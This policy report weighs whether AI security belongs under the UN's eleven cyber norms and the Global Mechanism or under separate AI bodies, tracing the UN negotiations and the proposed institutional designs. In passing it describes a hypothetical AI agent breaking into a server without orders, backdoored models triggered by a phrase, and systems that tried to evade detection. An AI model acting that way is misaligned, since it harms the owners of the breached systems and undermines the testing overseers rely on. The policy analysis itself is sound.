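# Should AI security be governed under UN cyber norms or a separate regime?

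## The UN's cyber framework and its new AI bodies

Since 1998, UN member states have negotiated over how governments should behave in cyberspace. Those talks have produced eleven voluntary norms and, since 2026, a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism. In 2025 the same states began to set up UN bodies for artificial intelligence. The question is whether states should apply the existing cyber framework to AI security problems or write rules and build institutions specifically for AI. It became pressing in 2026 because several UN processes started within months of each other: the Global Mechanism first met in March, governments held their first UN exchange on military AI in June, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July. Delegations also brought up AI at a session of the Global Mechanism that month. A government worried about an AI-driven attack can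 now raise it in several forums, but there is no agreed way of choosing between them.

### Four things called "AI security"

Part of the difficulty is the phrase itself, which people use for at least four different problems.

AI misuse means people using AI to carry out or speed up harmful acts, here mainly cyberattacks. A criminal gang might use a language model to search a hospital's software for flaws and write the code to exploit them. The security of AI systems means protecting models, their data and the data centres they run on. The standard worry is that an intelligence service could steal a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and then run the model on its own machines.

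In a loss of control, an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, with no human attacker directing it. For example, a company might tell an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to collect data, and the agent might break into another organisation's server to get it. Finally, AI in the military domain means armed forces' use of the technology, such as software that picks out possible targets from drone footage and shows them to a commander.

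Misuse, theft and loss of control overlap, since a thief can use a stolen model for an attack and an army can lose control of a system. But the choice between UN cyber norms and a separate regime may well differ among them. Misuse and theft look much like the cases cyber diplomats have handled for years, which involve an intruder, a victim and a state from whose territory the intruder worked. An AI agent that breaks into a server without anyone's orders fits that pattern poorly.

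### How the cyber norms came about

According to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, Russia put cybersecurity on the UN's agenda in 1998 by introducing a draft resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security. The Assembly was concerned that states or others might use information and communications technology (ICT), the UN's term for the field, in ways that endanger international stability. The talks have stayed in the First Committee ever since, which helps explain why they focus on peace between states and only marginally address ordinary crime and the safety of commercial products.

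For most of two decades, Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), small groups of selected states, did the work. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a history from the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, traces their slow progress. In 2010, the second GGE could report only that states lacked a shared understanding of which norms applied. The third concluded in 2013 that international law applies to the use of ICT. The fourth, which sat from July 2014 to June 2015, wrote the eleven norms. The General Assembly welcomed its report without a vote in resolution 70/237 and called on all members to be guided by it.

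The experts lettered the norms from (a) to (k). In shortened form, states should:

- (a) cooperate to make the use of ICT more stable and secure;
- (b) consider all the relevant information when an incident occurs, including how hard it is to attribute;
- (c) not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by means of ICT;
- (d) exchange information and help each other prosecute terrorist and criminal use of ICT;
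- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression;
- (f) not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that breaches international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure;
- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
- (i) take reasonable steps to keep supply chains secure, and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
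- (j) encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly, and share remedies;
- (k) not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, nor use their own teams for attacks.

Only norms (c), (f) and (k) are restraints. The other eight are actions for governments to take, mostly at home or in cooperation with each other. All eleven are voluntary, non-binding and addressed to states, so a company that trains AI models has no duties under them and is affected only through its own government's laws and practices. Whether governments have obeyed the norms is disputed. Stated support is broad: Kastelic found no state on record as explicitly opposing them, although some delegations doubted their legitimacy or their effect. The doubts about legitimacy probably arise partly because a small group wrote the rules for every state.

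In 2018 the talks split in two. Russia and its partners wanted a forum open to every member, the United States and others wanted another GGE, and the General Assembly created both. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026), another UNIDIR study, gives the votes as 119 to 46 for the open forum, called the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), and 138 to 12 for the sixth GGE. With 193 members, at least 64 states must have voted for both. The two bodies worked side by side until 2021, and both ended with consensus reports. The GGE added guidance on how to put each norm into practice. But two sets of meetings on one subject strained smaller countries' staff and budgets, and many of these countries came away wanting a single track. A second forum for AI could create the same strain.

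A second OEWG ran from 2021 to 2025 and spent much of its time debating whether the existing voluntary norms were enough. Most states that spoke on the norms thought the existing eleven were sufficient and wanted them carried out. A minority, including Iran and Pakistan, held that voluntary norms could not cope with growing threats, and Russia circulated a draft treaty. When the OEWG's Chair invited ideas for specific new norms in early 2024, some of the proposals from states and non-state bodies dealt with AI, as Kastelic recounts. The final report, which states adopted by consensus in July 2025, added no new norms. States did not adopt the Chair's draft checklist for helping governments carry out the existing norms, and left it for further discussion. The General Assembly then endorsed the report, including its plan for a permanent forum, in resolution 80/16.

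### What the framework contains and how the Global Mechanism works

The norms are part of a body of agreements that this report calls the UN cyber framework. Diplomats divide it into five pillars: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity-building. Threats became a separate pillar only in 2025, and only implicitly, according to *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, an analysis by the European think tank interface. The international law pillar rests on the agreement that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace, though states still argue about how. Confidence-building measures are practical steps to keep misunderstandings from becoming crises. States have agreed on eight, including a global directory of diplomats and technicians whom a government can contact after an incident. Capacity-building helps countries that lack the people or equipment to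 defend themselves.

All five pillars are on the agenda of the Global Mechanism, a subsidiary body of the General Assembly that reports to the First Committee. It runs in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, the full membership meets in a plenary session, and two "dedicated thematic groups" meet separately for more detailed discussion. In the fifth year, a review conference decides how the forum will continue. The Mechanism works by consensus, so in principle any of 193 states can block a decision. Only the plenary can make decisions, while the thematic groups are informal and send it recommendations.

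One of the groups will work on capacity-building. The other has the task of "addressing specific challenges in the sphere of ICT security", which is vague because states disagreed about what the groups should cover. Russia wanted one group for each pillar, while the EU wanted three groups built around practical problems: resilience, incidents and stability. In interface's reading, the final wording more or less combines the EU's three groups into one. This group is also the most obvious place to discuss AI if states want to spend more than the few minutes available in plenary. States can set up further groups for particular topics, but again only by consensus.

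States have little time for any of this, with only ten working days of meetings in 2026 besides a two-day organisational session in March. The first substantive plenary ran from 20 to 24 July, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the first thematic meetings for 7–11 December. The March session showed that the consensus rule can extend to procedural matters. Digital Watch reports that the Chair proposed to appoint the leaders of the thematic groups, and that the EU, Japan, Egypt, Nigeria and many others supported this. Russia, Iran, China and a few more replied that all members must agree on the names. States also disagreed about who should choose the topics. Several Western delegations suggested starting with ransomware and critical infrastructure, but Iran and Russia insisted that every topic needed consensus, and states did not settle the question at that session.

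The rules on outside participation matter more for AI than they did for earlier cyber talks because a few companies hold so much of the knowledge about advanced models. Businesses, academics and most campaign groups can attend the plenaries if no state objects. If a state objects, the Chair consults for up to three months, and the applicant is then admitted only by consensus. Those admitted may speak in a dedicated session and submit papers, but UNODA's rules describe their role as "strictly consultative". Canada and like-minded states believe the 2025 agreement gives experts wider access to the thematic groups, but Iran and Russia disagree.

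### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The AI track is much younger. In September 2024 world leaders agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding statement on digital cooperation that promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular intergovernmental discussion. The UN General Assembly set up both on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

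The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel summarizes existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one report a year, and adds thematic briefs where it sees a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe dangers and how well various remedies have worked, but it has no mandate to tell governments which remedy to choose. It also cannot inspect laboratories or investigate incidents.

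The Global Dialogue is the political half. Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" meet for up to two days a year to hear the Panel's report and discuss AI governance. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is first on the list of subjects, but most of the list covers other topics, such as poorer countries' access to computing power, human rights and open-source models. The Assembly tied the Dialogue to sustainable development and the digital divide, and security is only a small part of it. Companies and civil society take part in the meeting itself, unlike in the Global Mechanism. The Dialogue makes no binding decisions and usually produces a summary by two co-chairs, who in 2026 were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

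After Geneva, the Dialogue moves to New York in 2027. The co-chairs of that second meeting must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Any such understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. At that review the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their present terms, whereas the cyber forum is permanent.

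In the preamble of resolution 79/325, the Assembly limited the resolution and "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain. The UN draft of June 2025 applied this limit only to the resolution. Negotiators extended it to the two bodies' activities in the UN draft of July 2025.

Even so, the limit applies only to AI for military purposes. The text does not stop the Panel from studying criminal misuse of commercial models, the theft of model weights, or loss of control over a civilian system. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counts the Panel among the efforts to understand what civilian AI means for peace and security. Cases on the border are harder. If a military cyber unit uses a commercial model to break into a foreign network,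 the purpose is military and the Panel would presumably have to leave it alone. The cyber framework has no comparable exclusion, so a state could raise the same operation in the Global Mechanism.

The agreement of August 2025 has since weakened. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, voted on a Russian draft supporting the two bodies' work, as the legal news agency RAPSI reported in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). It passed by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) puts the abstentions at 47 and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) at 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which goes to the full Assembly in December.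 Many of the governments that voted against it had allowed resolution 79/325 to pass a year earlier, so the 57 votes should not be read as opposition to a UN role in AI as such. But a Russian text on AI governance evidently divides the membership along much the same lines as a Russian text on cyberspace.

### The military track

The General Assembly's First Committee handles both military AI and cyber, but under separate agenda items. The Netherlands and South Korea led the first resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life cycle and asked the Secretary-General for a report, which came out in 2025. In December 2025, a second resolution, 80/58, provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. In the passage UNODA quotes, the Assembly opened them to all states, the Red Cross,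 academics, civil society and industry. The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026 and were the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third resolution on military AI with the support of 171 states, and this one provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, as Nguyen reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). First Committee resolutions then go to the full Assembly. A structured dialogue is more than a one-off meeting but less than a standing body like the Global Mechanism. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), published in July by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, had already suggested that the exchanges might grow into a single permanent forum, but warned that the great powers were reluctant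 to make norms together. Their voting record supports this warning, since the United States and Russia both opposed the Assembly's resolutions on military AI in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

States have divided the work further within the military field. In December 2025, the Assembly passed a separate resolution on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, which ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) discusses. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, have had their own talks for more than a decade, mainly under a 1981 convention on conventional weapons and in another Group of Governmental Experts. In November 2026, the 128 states at a conference on these weapons agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. Nearly 100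 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban, The Brussels Times reported in *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), but the conference did not agree to do so.

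## The case for applying the existing cyber norms

Supporters of the cyber framework first point out that it governs how states behave. If a government's hackers shut down a foreign power grid, the UN Charter and the norm on critical infrastructure apply whether the hackers wrote the code themselves or had a model write it. In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) call international law "technology-neutral" and think AI is unlikely to challenge it radically, as long as governments discuss only how people use the technology.

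The argument also rests on the claim that AI lets attackers work faster and strike more often, and lets people with little skill join in, but doesn't change the targets or the kinds of damage. Rules about targets and damage should therefore still fit. Rice and Lindsey Curtet based this view on expert workshops and on reports in which Google and OpenAI described how hackers were using their models. Both companies had seen hackers save time on research and troubleshooting, but neither had seen a new kind of malware. Those reports date from October 2024 and January 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents carried out intrusions.

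Sithuraj Ponraj, who directs international cyber policy at Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, still held much the same view at a July 2026 roundtable transcribed in the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*. He said that attackers may now exploit a flaw within days or hours, where it once took them weeks. He called the change fundamental, but described it as one of speed, scale and accessibility, and added that AI mostly finds existing weaknesses faster.

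If both claims hold, states should first work out what their existing commitments require when AI is involved, and write new rules only for gaps they have found. The framework allows for additions. In the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report*, states recalled that "additional norms could be developed over time". Kastelic's list includes two of the AI proposals made in those talks. South Africa wanted a norm against AI-powered operations and attacks on AI systems, and Bangladesh wanted states to ensure that AI in their ICT systems is transparent, accountable and unbiased. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to interpret existing commitments or write new rules first, and who has to prove that a gap exists.

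There are practical reasons to start with the existing text. James A. Lewis writes in *UN Norms*, a March 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that current politics leave no space for any new UN agreement on norms. A government that suffers an AI-driven attack next year will be able to cite the Charter and the eleven norms, but probably nothing newer. The UN's cyber talks also include every member state. Rice and Lindsey Curtet cite a UN advisory body's comparison of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, which found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. Participation is a weaker reason than it was in early 2025, because the Global Dialogue has since given every government a seat on AI as well.

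### A five-step test for new rules

Pablo Rice, who runs the Paris Peace Forum's cyber and emerging technology programme, and Charlotte Lindsey Curtet, an independent adviser, wrote their study for the Forum, which brings together governments, companies and civil society. They published it for the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Contributors came from UNIDIR, INTERPOL, universities and several cybersecurity companies, and three companies, including Microsoft, helped pay for the work. Many of the people involved work in cybersecurity, so a preference for cybersecurity frameworks is unsurprising.

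The centre of the study is a method for deciding whether an AI-driven cyber risk needs a new framework. Policymakers would go through five steps:

1. Check whether the risk falls within the scope of existing cybersecurity frameworks.
2. Assess whether the measures in those frameworks deal with every aspect of it.
3. Identify what they miss or cover only partly, and ask whether extra measures or adapted policies could fill the gap.
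4. Compare the resources and practical difficulties of adapting a framework with those of creating one.
5. Choose between the two and draw up a plan for carrying out the choice.

If a criminal gang uses a commercial model to hack hospitals abroad, the attack is plainly within the scope of the cyber framework, and the norms on critical infrastructure, requests for help and use of territory cover much of it. But the company running the model may be the first to notice the attack, and no norm requires it to warn anyone. Governments could address this by adding guidance to an existing norm or by negotiating a new agreement on reporting AI incidents. They would probably choose guidance because it would be easier.

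The authors present the method as provisional, and it does need work. They do not say who would carry out the assessment, which matters in a forum where one state can block a decision. The fourth step includes the burden of adapting or creating rules but not the harm of leaving a gap, which favours existing rules. The method also covers only deliberate hostile use, so it excludes an agent that breaks into a server without anyone's orders. Rice and Lindsey Curtet do single out such agents as a possible exception to their argument, because the harm may come from "unintended or emergent behaviors", and they call for an urgent analysis of what responsible behaviour would mean in that case.

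Their survey supports the cyber framework less strongly than their conclusions do. Over four weeks in early 2025, they collected answers from 50 people in 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America. All belonged to the community around the Paris Call, a 2018 declaration on security in cyberspace. Respondents wanted governments to prioritise both a new global forum for AI risks and the expansion of existing ICT forums. An international regulatory framework specifically for AI was also among their five most requested measures. Fifty volunteers cannot represent world opinion, but even these people, who were already involved in cyber policy, did not want to rely on cyber forums alone.

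Rice and Lindsey Curtet also acknowledge cyber diplomacy's weaknesses. Talks take years and often end in voluntary norms with no means of enforcement. Poorer states, unlike richer ones, often cannot keep experts at the talks for that long, and companies and researchers who understand the technology have mostly been limited to observing. Governments struggle to agree on which threats to tackle first, and overlapping laws and technical standards make compliance harder for companies. States also seldom name attackers publicly, which weakens deterrence. These weaknesses count against using cyber diplomacy for a technology that changes every few months. Rice and Lindsey Curtet respond that a broad new agreement covering all AI-driven risks is unlikely, and might be too rigid to keep up anyway.

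### Asking what each norm means for AI

Singapore's proposal is more concrete. At the July roundtable, held during the Global Mechanism's first substantive plenary, Ponraj suggested going back to the 2015 norms and asking what each one means for AI "as a tool, a target, or a threat". Defenders can use AI as a tool, attackers can target AI systems, and AI can itself be a threat. He took the approach from the ASEAN governments, which worked out what each norm would require of them in practice and then what skills and equipment they would need. Applying the eleven norms to the three roles gives 33 questions, which a thematic group could work through in a few sessions if Russia, Iran and others agree to put AI on its agenda.

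Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's security and technology programme and contributed to the Paris Peace Forum study, named four links between AI and the Mechanism's work at the same roundtable:

- Weaknesses in AI systems are a possible new threat, particularly as governments rush to build AI into health care, courts or water management and leave security until later.
- Data centres and cloud services need protection, since most countries will depend on shared ones.
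- AI affects how states carry out existing norms, such as those on critical infrastructure and on reporting vulnerabilities.
- Countries will need help both to defend themselves with AI and to respond when someone attacks their AI systems.

He also warned against treating "AI and cyber" as a single subject, and doubted that ten days of meetings a year could solve the problem. According to the United Nations transcript, he recommended a channel to the Global Dialogue, where much of the relevant expertise has gathered. He therefore favors using the cyber forum and connecting it to the AI one.

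His institute, UNIDIR, is less certain that the two subjects fit together. In *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* (April 2026), it judged that governance of the overlap between AI and ICT security "does not clearly fit" the five pillars, and proposed discussing the gap in the Global Mechanism, among other places. Also for UNIDIR, Lopez Conte (2026), in *From Cyberspace to AI*, draws lessons from ICT security about cooperation, accountability and confidence-building that could help future talks on military AI.

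### Four norms in AI cases

How far Singapore's approach can go depends on the wording of the norms, and four of them bear most directly on AI.

Norm (f) covers activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its services to the public. If a government directs an AI agent to shut down another country's power grid, the norm applies as it would to any other attack. The norm is harder to apply to attacks on AI infrastructure. Suppose hospitals in several countries run their diagnostic software in one foreign data centre. An attack on it would interrupt care at all of them, but each government decides what counts as its critical infrastructure and may overlook a data centre abroad. States could agree on guidance that such data centres count. Kastelic reports that during the OEWG, delegations made similar cases for hospitals, election systems and the technical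 core of the internet.

Guidance would help less with the word "intentionally". If a military uses an AI agent to attack one computer and the agent spreads to a water plant, the government can say that it never meant to harm the plant. The norm also doesn't cover the theft of model weights, because an intruder can copy them without damaging anything or interrupting any service.

Under norm (i), on supply chains, states should also act against malicious tools and "harmful hidden functions". The last term fits AI well, because someone who tampers with a model's training data can make it behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input and then, for instance, write insecure code. To carry out the norm, governments could require suppliers to document where a model and its data came from. Some delegations have already proposed similar transparency for ordinary software, through a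 "bill of materials" that lists a program's components.

The part about malicious tools is much harder to apply, because a general-purpose model is not malicious in itself. The same model can help an engineer find a flaw to fix or a criminal find one to exploit. If states read the norm as a call to restrict capable models, defenders would lose access to them too. At the July roundtable, a representative of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, said the company had used open models to investigate an intrusion because the safeguards on commercial ones blocked the work. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can recall every copy, and the norm gives no guidance on whether states should allow publication.

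The first difficulty with norm (j), on reporting vulnerabilities, is that AI greatly increases the number of reports. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, told the roundtable that attacks on flaws nobody has yet patched used to be rare and would become commonplace. To take the norm seriously, governments would need reporting channels that can handle many more findings and a way to help hospitals and small towns that lack the staff to install fixes quickly. Some industrial systems cannot be patched quickly, as Ponraj pointed out, so their operators need other protection in the meantime.

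A flaw in an AI model may have no patch. If a researcher finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, the developer may be able to make the trick harder but not impossible, and publishing the details would help attackers. The norm on reporting flaws also leaves open who should get early access to the models that are best at finding them, and that access may determine which countries can fix their software in time. Because states only have to "encourage" reporting, an intelligence agency can keep a flaw secret for its own use and still claim to respect the norm.

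Norm (c), that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts, is probably the most useful of the four in an emergency. If an agent running in a Dutch data centre attacked a Kenyan bank's network, Kenya could notify the Netherlands, which should then take reasonable steps to stop the attack, for example by having the data centre's operator suspend the account. Under the guidance the GGE added in 2021, governments do not have to monitor everything that happens on their networks, but they are expected to act once they know about an attack. However, an agent may finish its attack before a diplomat reads the message, so the procedure would have to become much faster.

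The norm also raises legal problems. It covers "internationally wrongful acts", which strictly speaking only a state can commit, so a crime by a private gang does not obviously qualify, and an action that no human ordered qualifies even less clearly. States have often ignored this point when discussing ransomware. Bangladesh suggested closing the gap with a norm under which states would hold companies and individuals on their territory accountable. Governments also disagree about whether the duty is binding. According to Kastelic, the Netherlands and Iran have argued for a legal obligation, and Israel and Portugal for a voluntary expectation. The word "territory" is also hard to apply when a company in one country trained the model, a server in a second runs it and a customer in a third gives it instructions.

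New guidance could settle several of these points, but it would reach companies only through their governments, and one roundtable participant objected that states struggle to regulate powerful models at all. As a partial answer, Persi Paoli pointed to a UNIDIR project in which governments and companies describe responsible industry behaviour for military AI, which he thought could carry over to cyber. The project is meant to clarify what each side can expect of the other, without creating new commitments.

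### The compliance record

The most damaging objection is that states have repeatedly broken the norms with few consequences. In June 2017 attackers hid destructive malware, known as NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware spread well beyond Ukraine and crippled companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and Russia denied it. Less than three years before the attack, Russia had been a member of the group that wrote the norms on supply chains and critical infrastructure.

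On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut internet connections in Ukraine and other parts of Europe. The EU, Britain and the United States attributed it to Russia that May. In 2024, American agencies and their allies reported that the Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside American energy, water and transport networks, in some cases for at least five years, preparing to disrupt them in a conflict. China rejected the accusation.

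Volt Typhoon also shows a gap in the rules themselves, since norm (f) covers damage and impairment but not an intruder who gains access and waits. Lewis proposes a new norm against placing malware on another country's infrastructure in peacetime for later use. He is not optimistic about enforcement, and in the RUSI commentary he calls the lack of accountability the chief problem with the cyber norms, which states have "often observed in their breach". He also recalls that the United States and China agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. The agreement collapsed within months, partly because they disagreed about when national security justified such theft.

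In 2020 the EU sanctioned the Russian military intelligence unit it held responsible for NotPetya, and American prosecutors charged six of its officers. But individual governments and the EU took these measures without any UN procedure, and the measures evidently did not deter the attack on Viasat.

Defenders of the norms reply that, even when violations go unpunished, the norms give governments a shared basis for public accusations. When the EU condemned the Viasat attack, it could describe Russia's conduct as contrary to expectations that every UN member, including Russia, had set. Without the norms, the EU could still have complained, but with less justification. The difficulty is proving who was responsible, which AI is unlikely to make easier. Russia has demanded "undisputable technical facts", and some governments dismiss any accusation by a single state as political. China, Cuba and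 Pakistan have called for an impartial international mechanism to determine responsibility.

The second, practical reply is that governments could already use the global points-of-contact directory for an AI incident. Several states told the OEWG that the directory can help them carry out norm (c). Lewis objects that most of the governments exchanging information this way have no intention of attacking each other, and that the measures lack a way for the few capable adversaries to deal with one another directly.

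Defenders also point to the growing number of governments that have published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace. These statements make it harder for a state to change its legal position after an attack. About 30 states had issued one by early 2025, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts 37 in October 2026. That is still fewer than one in five UN members, and the statements leave out much of what governments would need to say about AI agents.

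These replies make a fair case for keeping the norms as a way to name misconduct and get in touch during a crisis, but they do little to show that the norms prevent serious attacks by determined states. In *A UN Effect*, a study of how the EU carries out the norms, Pawlak (2026) likewise argues that agreement alone does not improve security and that the effect depends on what governments do afterwards. The same would be true of a treaty on AI. Lewis thinks international inspections for cyber weapons would be technically difficult and politically unacceptable, and governments that refuse to show inspectors their hacking tools will not readily open their AI laboratories either. However, a large AI data centre is far easier to find than malware.

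## The case for separate AI institutions

The cyber norms set out what states expect of each other, whereas people who want separate AI institutions usually start from the model and the company that trains it. Some never mention the UN's cyber talks. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI. His *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) asks who has the power to govern AI. Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, he defends the UN as the place to govern it. Neither discusses the Global Mechanism. Both argue for AI institutions, but that is not quite an argument against using the cyber norms.

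### Companies make the main decisions

A handful of private firms decide which frontier (most advanced) AI models to build, how quickly to build them, what safeguards to include and when to release them. Chesterman sees this concentration as the greatest barrier to coordinated action. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to keeping their digital legislation in line with international law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. The cyber norms are political commitments among states, so they place even fewer expectations on companies.

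A company could release a model that finds software flaws faster than hospitals can fix them. The release could endanger every country, even though no state would have acted against another.

Chesterman acknowledges that governments have some power. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government also caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. But few governments have this kind of power. Kenya or Brazil can complain to Washington about a model and restrict it at home, but cannot make its developer change it.

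States would still have to apply an AI treaty to companies through national law, so a treaty alone would not solve this. A new body could, however, let companies make commitments of their own. On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies signed the same text in Paris, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The signatories accepted responsibility according to their role and promised independent evaluation overseen by national authorities. In the Global Mechanism, companies can only speak and submit papers. The Paris commitments are voluntary too, and the first list of signatories did not include Google, Meta or any Chinese company.

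### Some dangers arise during development

In June 2026, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, called for an international organization that could help the world slow frontier AI development when necessary. Anthropic had written a week earlier that a slowdown would probably be good if it were possible, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. Anthropic was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models train more advanced successors.

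If a model inside a company's data centre helps design a successor that the engineers do not understand, nobody has attacked a network and nothing has crossed a border. The UN norms on territory and critical infrastructure become relevant only once harm is under way, when it may be too late to regain control. Governments would need rules that apply earlier, such as tests before release or a way to pause a training run. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a September 2026 call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

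OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial interests in how governments write such rules. A company also risks little by asking for a slowdown as long as no organization can impose one. But these companies see their models before anyone else, so their warnings are worth taking seriously. National laws could require the same tests, but a government may fear that if it slows its own companies, foreign ones will continue. That fear is the main reason to seek an international agreement.

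### Biological weapons and loss of control

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which presided, argued that AI makes dangerous expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Global Mechanism's mandate covers only the cyber field.

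Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named biological weapons and loss of control. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a September 2025 appeal, had listed similar dangers, including engineered pandemics.

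A person can use an AI model to make a virus more infectious without attacking any computer, so the cyber norms do little to address this risk. States may not need a new AI body to address it, however. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, and states could use that treaty to negotiate Amodei's suggested ban on using AI to develop them. The convention's main weakness is that it has no inspectors, and a ban negotiated under it would have the same problem.

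Loss of control is a stronger reason for a separate institution, because no existing treaty body deals with it. A civilian system that escapes its developer's control resembles an industrial accident more than an attack. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because operators reported accidents and near misses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites several authors who want similar systems for AI, one of whom recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will report. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common international definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. A reporting system is probably the easiest part of a separate regime to create, because states could set it up without first agreeing on limits for AI.

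### Evaluation and verification

A limit on AI is only as effective as the means of checking it. Evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into the payroll server in a copy of a company network. Verification establishes whether someone is keeping a promise, such as not to train a model above an agreed size. Amodei proposed international systems for both, and Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks.

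*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. The Global Mechanism has no testers. States could in theory give it a technical staff, but only by consensus.

Evaluation is much more developed than verification. The Paris signatories promised common technical standards, a shared public repository and the publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format. But even with good tests, testers can miss an ability that users later discover. Bengio also told the Council that some systems had tried to evade detection, so a good test result may not show how a model will behave later. Verification between rivals is harder still, because a government may refuse to let foreigners see its most valuable technology.

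### How the designs compare

People often propose an "AI agency" without saying what it would do. The main designs differ a good deal in function, membership and power.

| Design | Main function | Members | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel on the climate model | Summarize research for governments | Experts, 40 in the UN's case | Can describe dangers but not prescribe remedies |
| Inspectorate on the nuclear model | Set standards and check compliance | States that accept inspections | Inspections within agreed limits |
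| Network of national AI safety institutes | Develop and compare tests | Initially ten countries and the EU | None over its members or companies |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Widen access to AI and build skills | Open to any sovereign state | Unspecified in the proposed design |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Discuss risks and communicate about incidents | Two governments | No announced power to settle disputes or impose rules |
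| Manchester Compact, a British proposal | Agree principles for human control of AI | G20 governments, at least to begin with | Depends on what governments agree |

The scientific panel is the only one of these that the UN has already built for AI. It is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports gave governments a common account of global warming. But Chesterman observes that action on climate remains difficult despite fairly clear scientific agreement, and researchers agree far less about AI.

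The inspectorate is more ambitious and more controversial. Its model, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most of those analysing an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits. The agency has had trouble enforcing its rules even for uranium, and software is much easier to copy and hide. Private firms lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years. No event has yet united governments on AI as the bombing of Hiroshima did on nuclear weapons.

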